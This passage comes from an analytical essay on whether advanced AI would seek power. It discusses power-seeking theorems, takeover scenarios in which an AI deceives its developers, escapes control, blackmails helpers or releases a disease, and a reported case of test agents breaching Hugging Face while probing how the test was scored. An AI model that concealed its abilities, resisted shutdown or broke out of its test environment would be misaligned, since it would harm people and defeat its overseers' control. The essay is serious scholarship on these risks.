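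This tendency doesn't depend on every reward being equally likely. If the left room is best under some goal, swapping its reward with that of a room on the right produces a goal under which going right is best. Turner and colleagues use such swaps to prove that, in environments with enough symmetry, at least as many goals favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possibilities. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore tends to avoid the ghosts, even though most of the reward functions in question don't resemble the game's score.

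Seeking power is not the best choice by definition. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one route takes an agent to a position with a power of 0.75, from which it can reach any of three end states. A more direct route takes it to a position with a power of about 0.67, from which it can reach only two of them. The direct route is better for two-thirds of goals, because the agent's favourite end state is one of those two and the other route would be a detour.

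The measure also assumes that the agent always makes the best possible choice. A person could buy next week's winning lottery ticket by picking the right numbers, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win. In the terms of the dispute over resources, the formula assumes perfect conversion. Turner and colleagues offer a variant that averages over what the agent would actually do. By that standard, an agent gains power as it learns about its environment, and a position with two options it can find may be worth more than one with three options of which it will find only one.

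The formula measures power-to, since it includes no actor other than the robot. Any people in the corridor count as part of the building. If someone unlocks a fourth door for the robot, the robot's power increases whether or not that person loses anything.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they do not yet formally understand when, or why, seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone else. They also caution that they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Their theorems apply to agents that act perfectly in finite environments, whereas most real tasks involve information that the agent doesn't have.

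### Why knowing the goal still matters

The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the thesis for a wider range of agents, including those that don't collect rewards step by step. His agent faces a series of choices, with chance events along the way, and picks whatever has the highest expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Tarsney asks whether an observer can predict that the agent will seek power while knowing almost nothing about its goals, except that it isn't indifferent to everything.

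Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes it can bring about and the range of probabilities it can give them. If one position offers all the options of another and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing capacity might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

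Survival is a good example, because an agent that no longer exists cannot affect anything. An agent that survives can usually bring about the same result as its absence would by doing nothing, so survival removes none of its options and normally gives it many more.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that defining "power" so that its usefulness is a tautology, for example as the ability to pursue one's ends without any drawback, makes the thesis uninteresting. Tarsney concedes that some of his results are elementary, but points out that they also imply that an agent who would be better off in the more powerful position should accept at least a small chance of a bad outcome to get there.

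A more serious limitation is that real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, "veto", the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/3. In another, "boost", it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/6. It is not obvious which position gives the agent more power.

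Whether an agent prefers the veto or the boost depends on what it wants. An agent that is easy to please might give three outcomes a value of 1 and the remaining one a value of 0. It would prefer the veto, which guarantees it a value of 1, to the boost, which has an expected value of 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome a value of 1 and the other three a value of 0. It would prefer the boost, which has an expected value of 1/2, to the veto, which has an expected value of 1/3.

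Tarsney uses choices like this one to prove that no ranking of all possible positions by power can reliably predict which of two positions an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Averaging over goals, as Turner and colleagues do, produces a complete ranking, but it requires an assumption about how likely each goal is. If the values of the four outcomes are random numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, then the veto and the boost are each worth 0.6 on average, even though each of the agents just described would clearly prefer one to the other.

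These trade-offs matter much less as power becomes close to absolute. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so an agent that had it could not do better in any other position, whatever its goals were. Almost absolute power would be almost as attractive. The thesis therefore predicts most about agents with a good chance of getting such power. It may predict very little in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out some pleasant alternatives, such as the quiet private life Tarsney mentions.

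The thesis gives little reason to expect an AI system to try to dominate the world if it would probably fail. This makes it hard to argue that AI will dominate by first showing that AI systems in general would try, and only later asking whether any of them could succeed. Doubts about whether intelligence converts into control are also reasons to doubt that an AI would try to take over.

Developers also don't choose a system's goals at random, and they might train it to dislike power or to want what people want. Those who fear a takeover reply that developers could not be very confident, before releasing a system, that training had removed its tendency to seek power. Tarsney is unsure how hard this problem will be, but he says that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

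It is also unclear what a system would seek in practice. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, argue that nearly all capable agents will want plans that can survive surprises. Someone taking a bus to the airport, for example, is better placed if they have money for a taxi in case the bus breaks down. But what makes a plan robust depends on the goal, and money isn't much use to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk. Most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would avoid becoming president of the United States, even though nobody else has as much control over resources that matter to humanity.

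A system with robust plans might therefore not seek to control the things people need. It might even want people around to trade with, particularly if it had no physical presence of its own. It would be more dangerous if it regarded humans as a threat to its survival or needed huge quantities of a material that people also need. Levinstein and Rushing personally estimate a 25 per cent chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

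### When an AI gains power, who loses it?

Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. By his definition, each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has taken it from the others. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and won't defer to one another.

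Whether people would lose anything is the subject of Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that AI systems will seek power insatiably. For the sake of argument he assumes that they will seek a great deal of it, that they will succeed, and that they will not care about human flourishing. It is tempting to reason from there as follows:

1. When one party gains power, another loses it.
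2. AI systems will gain power.
3. Therefore people, or somebody at any rate, will lose power.

The argument looks valid only because it uses "power" in two senses. One party's gain is another's loss when the gain is illegitimate power-over. But the reason for expecting AI systems to gain power is instrumental convergence, which is about power-to. A scientist who gets rich by finding a cure for cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients, who can now do things they would have been too ill to do. An AI system's gain might also take nothing from others, so the conclusion does not follow.

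Bales distinguishes three ways that people might lose power. *Domination* means that an AI system has illegitimate power over them. Bales includes the word "illegitimate" because some power over others is harmless. A good basketball coach, for example, decides how the players train and who plays where, but with their consent and for their benefit. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build decent lives for themselves, with food, shelter and friends. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

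These losses need not occur together. If a single human dictator ruled the world using obedient AI systems, almost everyone would be subject to domination, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still be making the decisions. Someone who argues that AI will take over is therefore predicting different losses from someone who argues that a company or a state will become dominant, even if daily life would feel much the same under either.

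### Two ways to repair the argument

One way to fill the gap is to show that a system seeking power-to would also want power over people. Bales gives two reasons why it might. It might want to direct people's labour because they can do useful work for it, and to restrict their freedom because they can switch it off or build a rival. Since it would do this for its own purposes, the result would probably be domination, though that is less clear if it simply paid people to work.

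This version of the argument works only if the system's abilities fall within a certain range, which Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". A weaker system could not control people, and a stronger one would have little reason to, because it could do their work better than they can and would have nothing to fear from them. If AI improves gradually, it might have to pass through this zone. But the zone may not exist, because any system capable of controlling humanity might already have no reason to do so. Systems might also leave the zone soon after entering it, in which case people would lose control for a while and then be left to themselves.

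The zone is more plausible if one treats capability as a set of separate abilities. Bales notes that a system might be strong in the respects that matter for seizing power but weak in others. For example, a system that was superb at hacking could control the machines that people depend on but have no robots able to repair a power station. It would have power over the engineers while still needing them to do the repairs.

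Bales's other repair doesn't require the system to need anything from people. Getting or using power-to changes the world for everyone else. Some resources are scarce, and stealing them is sometimes easier than producing them. A system that took most of a region's electricity for its data centres could cause blackouts in hospitals without giving anyone an order. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that, in the extreme case, an AI may neither hate nor love you, but "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". This argument applies however capable the system is, because it doesn't depend on people being useful or dangerous to it.

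Whether either route leads to severe losses depends on the scope of the system's goals. A *broadly scoped* goal covers long periods and large scales. Bales compares two trading systems. The first has the goal of advising, within the next minute, on whether to buy a particular share. The second has the goal of making money, where more is always better and there is no limit on how or when. The first has no use for most of the world's resources, and who runs civilisation makes little difference to its goal. The second could always use more resources, and if it pursued its goal single-mindedly enough, it might try to suppress even slight human interference.

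Narrow goals don't fully protect against AI systems taking power. If taking control of civilisation were easy enough, a coalition of systems with modest goals might do it because it was a convenient way to achieve all their goals. Many systems that each took a little power might also take a great deal together. Bales mentions these possibilities but doesn't pursue them. He regards it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will have broadly scoped goals at all.

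People could also be disenfranchised while still living well. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The systems might leave the earth alone because they had some minimal concern for people, or because people had weapons destructive enough to make attacking not worth the risk. Humanity would then have no say in most of what happened in the galaxy. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this would be a real loss. If human weapons were what kept the systems away, the systems would also lack a decisive strategic advantage, since they could not safely take the planet where everyone lived.

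Bales ends with ten claims that bear on how likely radical disempowerment is. They include the claims that some systems will have broadly scoped goals, that people will voluntarily hand them substantial power, and that they will acquire more in ways that deprive others. Not all ten have to be true. He thinks the case for expecting human disempowerment is relatively strong if the assumptions of Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. An experiment showing that AI agents seek resources would support part of the case, but it would not show whether the agents wanted an unlimited amount or whether others would be deprived as a result.

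### Emperors, founders and farmers

Power over people also comes in more than one form, and an AI system might value some forms more than others. Zhu Di, the emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, received foreign envoys who brought him gifts and made a show of submission. He often sent them home with more valuable gifts. He had *dominance*, in the sense that others backed down before him, but it didn't get him favorable terms in these exchanges.

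Instagram had only 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. Kevin Systrom, one of its founders, therefore had few people to command, but the sale presumably gave him a lot of *bargaining power*. This is the ability to get things from others through exchange, and in practice it mostly means money.

During a smallpox outbreak in England in 1774, a dairy farmer called Benjamin Jesty deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox, a milder disease that he knew would protect them. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year, despite his authority and wealth. Jesty had power in the sense of being able to get what he wanted. Turner and colleagues' formula measures something like this ability, averaged over everything he might have wanted instead.

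Bargaining power is by far the most fungible of these. Knowing how to prevent smallpox, for example, doesn't help anyone prove a theorem. But money can buy only what somebody knows how to supply. In 1774 it could not reliably buy protection from smallpox, because hardly anyone knew how to prevent the disease and buyers could not tell those who did from charlatans.

A very capable AI might care about money and solving its own problems without wanting anyone to submit to it. People who picture an AI "taking over the world" often seem to imagine an emperor, which may be a mistake. Rank among animals seems to be a crude way to avoid damaging fights, and more capable agents might have better ways to settle their conflicts.

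A good objection to this is that law, taxation and defence all rest on dominance, however intelligent the parties are. An AI system that bought a power station would own it only as long as the courts upheld the sale and the army didn't seize it. And if intelligence became very cheap, clever solutions like Jesty's would no longer be scarce, so getting what you wanted would depend less on good ideas and more on who controlled the land, the energy supply and the police. A system that relied on money at first would then have good reason to care who commanded the police.

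## Do takeover arguments assume that force settles the matter?

*Hard power* is the ability to get compliance by threats, force or payment. A judge who threatens a silent witness with prison uses it, and so does a mining company that pays a farmer to leave his land. The political scientist Joseph Nye contrasted it with soft power, which works by attraction. Most accounts of AI takeover end with the AI using force, but it is often unclear whether the AI needs people to obey it. The answer affects how much we can learn about takeover from the history of threats and wars.

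### Taking things and making people hand them over

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished *brute force* from *coercion*. Brute force takes or keeps something regardless of what the other side wants, while coercion hurts people, or threatens to, so that they choose to hand it over. A bulldozer can push through a junction whatever the other drivers do, but someone in an ordinary car can only threaten a collision and hope the other driver values his own car.

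Coercion works through the victim's choice. The victim has to know what the coercer wants and believe that refusing will hurt and complying will not. Death is therefore a poor threat if the victim expects to be killed either way. Unlike brute force, which has to be used to achieve anything, coercion is most successful when nobody has to carry out the threat.

Coercion can also get things that brute force cannot. Schelling remarks that with force alone, one has to drag a horse to water, and it still won't drink. A policeman who knocks a man unconscious has to carry him to jail, but a painful hold on the arm gets the man to walk there himself. Brute force is enough only when the victim doesn't have to do anything, as when an army kills people or locks them up.

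The same violence can serve either purpose. According to Schelling, Genghis Khan at first exterminated the peoples he defeated, because he thought they would always be a danger. Later he made captives march in front of his army, so that anyone who resisted would have to kill women, children and old men first.

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, make a similar distinction, but they do not count force as power at all. They imagine a sentry who tells three men to halt or he will shoot. The first is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have stopped even if this one were unarmed, so the sentry has no power over him. The second tries to rush the gate, and the sentry kills him. The sentry has used force but not power, because the man never complied. The third wants to die, so he keeps walking until the sentry shoots him. Bachrach and Baratz think this man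 has power over the sentry, who would have faced prison or disgrace for letting him through.

On this view, a robber has power over a victim who surrenders his wallet but not over one he has to kill to get it. Killing the victim is partly a defeat for the robber, since his threat has failed. It may make his next threat more believable, but it can also backfire. When the Nazis shot civilian hostages to pacify occupied countries, resistance stiffened.

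Dahl's formula gives much the same result. Suppose that an AI system wants a power station to keep running, and that the engineers would keep it running with probability 0.9 if the system did nothing. If it kills them, the probability that they run the station falls to 0, so

M = 0 − 0.9 = −0.9.

If the AI instead ignores the engineers and builds its own power station, their conduct doesn't change and M is 0. An AI that killed everybody, or that could do without them, would have power-to but no power over anyone, like the superintelligence that covers the earth with datacentres. A history of failed threats is therefore good evidence about an AI that needs people to obey it, but weak evidence about one that doesn't.

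### Where the takeover arguments use force

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises the four phases of the takeover scenario in chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. First, researchers build an AI that keeps getting better at improving itself. The AI then takes over most of the work of improving itself and becomes superintelligent, acquiring whichever of Bostrom's superpowers it still lacks. Next, it makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be cooperative and, if necessary, escapes from human control. Finally, it carries out the plan openly.

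The first two phases involve no force, because people willingly supply the computers. The secret phase depends on deception, which fits neither of Schelling's categories. Bachrach and Baratz would class it with force, because people can't choose to refuse a demand they don't know about.

In the open phase, the AI uses brute force. Bostrom thinks this phase might begin with a strike against anyone able to resist, but that people might also die merely because the AI's construction projects destroyed their habitat. In that second case, the AI would kill people without giving them orders. As the Oxford Martin School (2014) put his comparison when the book came out, the survival of many animal species now depends more on what people do than on what the animals do.

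Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that a takeover wouldn't require superintelligence. He defines "defeat" as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems would aim to do this and would cooperate with one another, and asks only whether they would succeed.

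His main reason for thinking so is how many of them there could be. Using rough figures from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The amount of computing that produced the system could then run copies of it for a total of

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year, which is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

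In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly expects millions of copies of an AI model to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the physical world might respond too slowly for them to make full use of that speed.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the systems need a headquarters where people can't switch off the computers. The table sorts the steps by how each one works.

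| What the AI systems do | How it works |
|---|---|
| Promise helpers good treatment after the takeover | Payment |
| Blackmail other helpers, and threaten political leaders or chief executives | Coercion |
| Make a company believe that its AI systems are still working for it | Deception |
| Rent servers and buy property through their helpers | Payment |
| Become dangerous enough that governments hesitate to attack the headquarters | Coercion (deterrence) |
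| Disable other people's military equipment or take control of it | Brute force |
| Kill people or forcibly contain them | Brute force |
| Enslave people | Coercion |

In takeover arguments, AI systems use brute force mostly at the end. Before that, they need people to accept their offers, give in to their threats or believe their lies, and any of those people might go to the police. Karnofsky expects some such warning signs but doubts they would be enough to prevent a takeover, because in human revolutions people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

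*Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"*, a reply on the EA Forum, objects that the argument takes for granted that a huge population of AI systems can coordinate smoothly. Three hundred million people with the same employer would be a formidable army if they all wanted the same thing and trusted one another, but otherwise they might spend much of their time on internal conflicts. Copies of one AI system might cooperate more easily, or each might mainly pursue its own task. Karnofsky is right that the existence of many competing systems would not protect humans if those systems joined forces against them, but whether they would do so is in dispute.

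Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make an argument that relies more on brute force. In the central story of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), an AI called Sable escapes from the company that built it, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease. Many people die, but enough of the economy survives for Sable to use, and the survivors depend on AI more than before. Once machines can do everything Sable needs, it has no reason to keep anybody alive.

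Sable recruits helpers by paying and deceiving them. The disease is brute force rather than coercion, because nobody can avoid it by giving Sable what it wants. People later work in ways that suit Sable because they need what AI provides, so even this stage involves little coercion.

Yudkowsky stated the underlying assumption in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thinks a sufficiently intelligent system with a reasonable connection to the outside world could gain overwhelming capabilities that don't depend on human infrastructure.

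An AI in hiding has good reason to avoid threats, because communicating its intentions would expose it. Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, explains that Schelling saw coercion as violent communication about intentions and commitment. MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* predicts that a superintelligence would avoid causing any concern until it was confident that a first strike would succeed. If it did anything visible before then, it would probably be trying to distract people or sow chaos.

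Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how an actor could come to dominate the world, makes a related distinction between public and covert capabilities. Everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons, so it can threaten to use them. A drone swarm that an AI company had built in secret would be valuable only as long as the government didn't know about it. The company could not threaten anyone with the swarm without losing the advantage of surprise, so it would have to use it. Pimpale thinks that covert capabilities therefore tend to cause more harm. (A hidden AI could still blackmail somebody while posing as a human criminal, but it could hardly threaten a government with an army that the government didn't know existed.)

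### The American nuclear monopoly

In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Japan surrendered within days, although it still had millions of soldiers. In Schelling's terms this was coercion. Historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed to the surrender.

During the four years of the American nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union nevertheless helped communists take power across Eastern Europe, opposed an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin. It also kept developing its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949.

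The American nuclear monopoly may have kept Soviet forces from shooting down the aircraft that supplied West Berlin and from invading Western Europe. But Stalin might have held back anyway, so it is hard to say how much power the bomb gave the United States over him.

The threat was weaker than it sounds. In the middle of 1948 the United States had only about fifty atomic bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. It was also hard to believe that the Americans would destroy Moscow over who governed Czechoslovakia. In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of his book, Schelling points out that a country needs military capability to fight abroad, but to persuade others that it would do so despite great losses and risk, it must also communicate its intention.

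In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 *compellent* threats made from 1918 to 2001. In each, one state demanded that another change something, for example by giving up territory, and threatened force if it refused. (A deterrent threat is meant to stop the other side from changing things.) States with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and states without them about 32 per cent. Nuclear states still did no better once Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for other differences, such as the balance of conventional forces. They explain this by arguing that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing things, and that using them would do a state more harm than most disputes are worth.

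The percentages probably understate what nuclear weapons can do, because the list, like the record of wars, omits governments that gave in early. Nuclear states may also feel safe enough to make more ambitious demands, which are less likely to succeed. Still, the most destructive weapon in history doesn't obviously help its owners make other countries do things.

### An attacker that does not need people

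Soviet resistance mattered because the United States needed the Soviet government to do something, or at least to stop doing something. Stalin's refusal would have mattered little if the Americans had been able to disarm the country, run its railways and farm its land without any Russian help, but they were not. Even in 1966, when the American arsenal was far larger, Schelling thought the United States could destroy much of Russia but could not take it over and use its economy unless it threatened disaster to make people comply.

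The nuclear record is therefore weak evidence against a takeover by an AI that could run everything itself, but better evidence about the time before such an AI exists, when any AI system would need miners, engineers and workers in chip factories. A system that killed them would soon lose its electricity. It would have to pay them, deceive them, or threaten them and risk being refused, as nuclear states have been. So anyone who expects force to settle the matter assumes that, by the time the AI attacks, it can maintain itself without people or keep enough of them working.

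Brute force can also fail to destroy its target. A reader's comment at The Argument, an online magazine, gives the example of *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria. Humans are far more intelligent than the mosquito and would be glad to see it extinct, but are nowhere near getting rid of it. The comparison is imperfect, because humans have not tried as hard as they could, and mosquitoes, unlike people, don't depend on hospitals or supermarkets. But it does show that superior intelligence doesn't automatically make a large, scattered population easy to eliminate.

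If the would-be ruler is a state, it will nearly always need compliance, because its own soldiers must obey orders and it usually wants something from the countries it defeats. It also has to worry about retaliation. Pimpale argues that no advantage is decisive while an enemy can survive the first blow and answer with nuclear weapons. The advantage would be decisive only if the attacker could destroy those weapons or the leaders who could order their use, could shoot the missiles down, or faced an enemy unwilling to fire them.

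AI systems have already used something like brute force, though only against computers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluation organisation METR (August 2026), describes how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that were set up wrongly.

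The agents resembled Schelling's bulldozer in that they did not need anyone at Hugging Face to agree to anything. But the scope of what they did was access to machines and data, and the domain was a handful of organisations. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. The agents coerced nobody, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it had identified them, so they lacked the security from shutdown that Karnofsky's argument depends on. Their cooperation supports his assumption that AI systems could coordinate without people arranging it, although some 500 of them did not join in.

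### Would trade be cheaper than war?

Even an AI that could win a war might prefer not to fight one. War destroys things and kills people, so even the winner may end up with less than it could have got by agreement. The political scientist James Fearon made this the starting point of *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). By contrast, Schelling equated all-out war with a zero-sum game, in which one party gains everything and the other loses everything, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*.

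Suppose an AI system and humanity are disputing resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 whatever the outcome. On average the AI would get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, and humanity would get 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Any agreement that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than fighting. Fearon asked why two sides that could both gain from an agreement would ever fail to reach one.

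Bales gives several reasons why an AI might choose trade. People would probably retaliate against an attack, and could use the AI systems they still controlled. If there were several powerful systems, people might ally with some of them against the others. Trade can also make war less likely by giving both sides something to lose, although Bales cites research suggesting that trade with many partners can make war with any one of them more likely. He infers that trade might do most to keep the peace if there were only one advanced AI.

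Retaliation deters an AI only if it has something to lose. Schelling observed that a threat to damage a car doesn't work if nobody is in it. An AI system with goals does have something to lose, because it can't achieve them once people switch it off. It would have less to lose if it had hidden copies elsewhere.

Fearon's reasoning is also weaker evidence against domination than it seems. If the AI would win a war with probability 0.99 and lose only 0.01 of the value at stake by fighting, it would accept no less than 0.98 of that value. Both sides would still prefer some agreement to war, but humanity would get at most 2 per cent. People might live quite well on 2 per cent of a much richer world, but they would have got it under threat, so the AI would have hard power over them even if it never used force. Trade can also bring control, and Bales notes that critics have accused both China's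 Belt and Road Initiative and the institutions of the US-backed Bretton Woods system of this.

An AI above what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone would have little reason to fight people. But if it worried that they might build a rival, and hoped to use the resources of the whole solar system, it might consider the losses from a war on earth small by comparison.

Fearon argued that rational opponents fight mainly for two reasons. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that it has an incentive to misrepresent. In all three takeover arguments, the AI conceals its abilities while it is weak. Humans who think it has a 10 per cent chance of winning won't offer it much, even if the true figure is 70 per cent, and it can't correct them without alarming them.

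The other reason is that neither side can make a binding promise, which matters most when the balance of power is shifting. Suppose that humans could shut down an AI system today with probability 0.8, but by next year would have only a 0.1 chance. The resources are worth 1 in each of the two years, whoever wins a war keeps them for both, and war again costs each side 0.1. Fighting now is worth

2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5

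to humans. If they wait, the most they can get is 1 this year, when the AI might concede everything, and 0.2 next year, when it would rather fight than take less than 0.8. That makes 1.2, so they should attack now.

An agreement that gave humans 1.6 over the two years and the AI 0.4 would be better for both sides than war. But humans would have to receive at least 0.6 of that next year, and by then the AI would have no reason to give it to them. The AI could also expect an attack if humans noticed how fast it was gaining on them, so it has another reason to hide.

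The same problem can arise the other way round. An AI system with a temporary lead might expect its developers to replace it soon with a version they controlled better. If the developers promised it property and legal rights in exchange for cooperation, it would have to predict whether a later government would honour the promise. A government could seize the property of an AI that had no vote and no army. Courts might make such promises more believable, provided neither side became strong enough to ignore their rulings.

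The United States faced a shift of this kind after 1945, when its leaders knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell advocated a nuclear strike (brute force) or the threat of one (coercion) to stop it, according to the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*. Pimpale reports that senior officers also argued for preventive war, but that the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower later rejected such a war because "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". The shift in power gave the Americans a reason to attack, but they also had reasons not to. An AI that didn't care about people would lack Eisenhower's reason, though it might still hold back if it needed some of them alive.

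## Could an AI hold power by controlling what gets decided?

An AI system doesn't need to threaten the people who could switch it off if none of them proposes doing so. Someone who controls which proposals come up for decision can often get their way without force, payment or argument. Political scientists developed this idea in the 1960s, during a dispute over who ran New Haven, Connecticut.

### Who won in New Haven

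In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Dahl asked who actually runs a city where nearly every adult can vote but some people have far more money, education and access to officials than others. In 1957 the city's fifty largest property owners, fewer than one in 1,600 taxpayers, owned nearly a third of its property by assessed value. Sociologists who had studied Muncie and Atlanta had concluded that a wealthy elite ran those cities from behind the scenes, and some people in New Haven believed the same was true there.

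Dahl thought researchers could find out who held power by reconstructing actual decisions. He studied decisions about party nominations, public schools and urban renewal. Urban renewal was a federally funded programme for clearing and rebuilding districts that city leaders considered slums. He counted people as influential if they got a policy adopted or blocked one that others wanted. The *first face of power* is prevailing in open decisions like these.

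By this test the businessmen were not a ruling group. Dahl examined eight decisions about the schools, and people with official positions in the school system got their way in all but a few. Mayor Richard Lee drove urban renewal and had to coax business leaders into supporting it. Only a few people had much direct influence in any one area, but different areas mostly had different leaders. None of the fifty prominent citizens whom Dahl's team interviewed hinted at a secret group in charge. Dahl called this a pluralist system, and political scientists who shared his approach became known as pluralists.

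Applying the same test to AI would mean looking at open disagreements between systems and people to see who prevails. If a hospital's diagnostic system and its doctors disagree about a hundred patients, and the hospital follows the system for ninety of them, the system has a good deal of power of this kind. But if the doctors see only the patients the system flags, they can't openly disagree with it about the others, so the test won't count those cases.

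### Issues that never came up

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that Dahl had missed half of his subject, because people also exercise power by keeping issues from reaching a decision. This is called the *second face of power*.

Bachrach and Baratz found some of their evidence in Dahl's own book. A commission of prominent citizens advised the city on urban renewal, and because it neither initiated nor vetoed any of Mayor Lee's proposals, Dahl concluded that it had almost no power. But he also observed that Lee was very good at estimating what the commission would accept. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that the commission might have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would find worth fighting over. Dahl himself reasoned this way about voters, crediting them with a lot of indirect influence because politicians kept their likely reactions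 in mind.

Bachrach and Baratz took the term *mobilization of bias* from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. It means that an organisation's rules and habits make some issues easier to raise than others. A council that hears only written complaints, for example, will hear less from people who write badly. A *nondecision* results when people use such rules, or the community's values, to confine decision-making to safe issues.

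The sociologist Domhoff, in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, describes rules that had this effect on the schools Dahl studied. A Board of Finance, whose members came overwhelmingly from business, recommended a tax rate and prepared budget estimates. The elected aldermen could raise the tax rate but not lower it, and could cut the estimates but not increase them. An alderman therefore could not vote to spend more on schools than the board had proposed. The decisions Dahl examined, such as a programme of eye tests, were made within limits the board had set.

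Domhoff, a fierce critic of Dahl, may go too far in concluding that business had a "hammerlock" on the schools. The mayor appointed the board and could in principle have chosen other people. Dahl argued that mayors found it expedient to appoint businessmen because this gave the business community confidence in the city's finances. That could mean that business leaders had power over the mayor, or merely that he wanted their support and saw this as an easy way to get it.

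### Can anyone observe a non-event?

Pluralists objected that nobody can study decisions that were never made. New Haven did not vote on free bus travel, a ban on cars or the abolition of Yale. If each of these counted as a nondecision, a researcher could blame a hidden elite for anything that did not happen.

Crenson (1971), in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, answered this objection by comparing a city where an issue didn't come up with one where it did. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, both had filthy air, but East Chicago passed a law to control air pollution in 1949 and Gary did not until 1962.

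Crenson's explanation was that one company, U.S. Steel, had built Gary and dominated its economy, while East Chicago had several steel companies. U.S. Steel hardly needed to campaign against controls. Its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then take no position, which left activists with nobody to argue against. The company's reputation for power was enough to discourage people from pressing the issue. Using interviews from 51 American cities, Crenson also found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had such a reputation.

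Dahl's formula requires comparing what Gary did with what it might have done without a dominant company. East Chicago gives only a rough idea of the latter, because the cities differed in other ways. For instance, Gary also had a strong party organisation, which may have had its own reasons to avoid a divisive subject.

People in Gary may also have preferred the smoke to the risk of losing their jobs. In *Power*, Lukes (2005) thinks it reasonable to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, as long as clean air does not mean unemployment. If steelworkers had weighed the two and chosen their jobs, the absence of a pollution law would be weak evidence that anybody had suppressed their wishes. It would be much stronger evidence if they feared for their jobs because they expected the company to punish the city.

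Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, criticized the idea of a nondecision on different grounds, arguing that it confuses covert control by a particular actor with a bias that is part of how a community works. He also thought that researchers could learn whatever they needed by studying decisions. Crenson's comparison answers that second claim well, since a list of Gary's decisions in the 1950s would not have shown that anything was missing. But the distinction between control and bias is important for AI. A system might leave out an option because defeating it would serve the system's goals or those of the company that made it. It might also leave out an option because similar ones were rare in its training data, in which case the omission need not serve anyone's purpose.

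### How the order of votes can decide the result

Control over the agenda can matter even when every option comes to a vote. Suppose the nine-member council is choosing between an arena (A), a bus station (B) and a clinic (C) for an empty site, and its members form three blocs of three.

| Bloc | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Councillors 1–3 | Arena, bus station, clinic |
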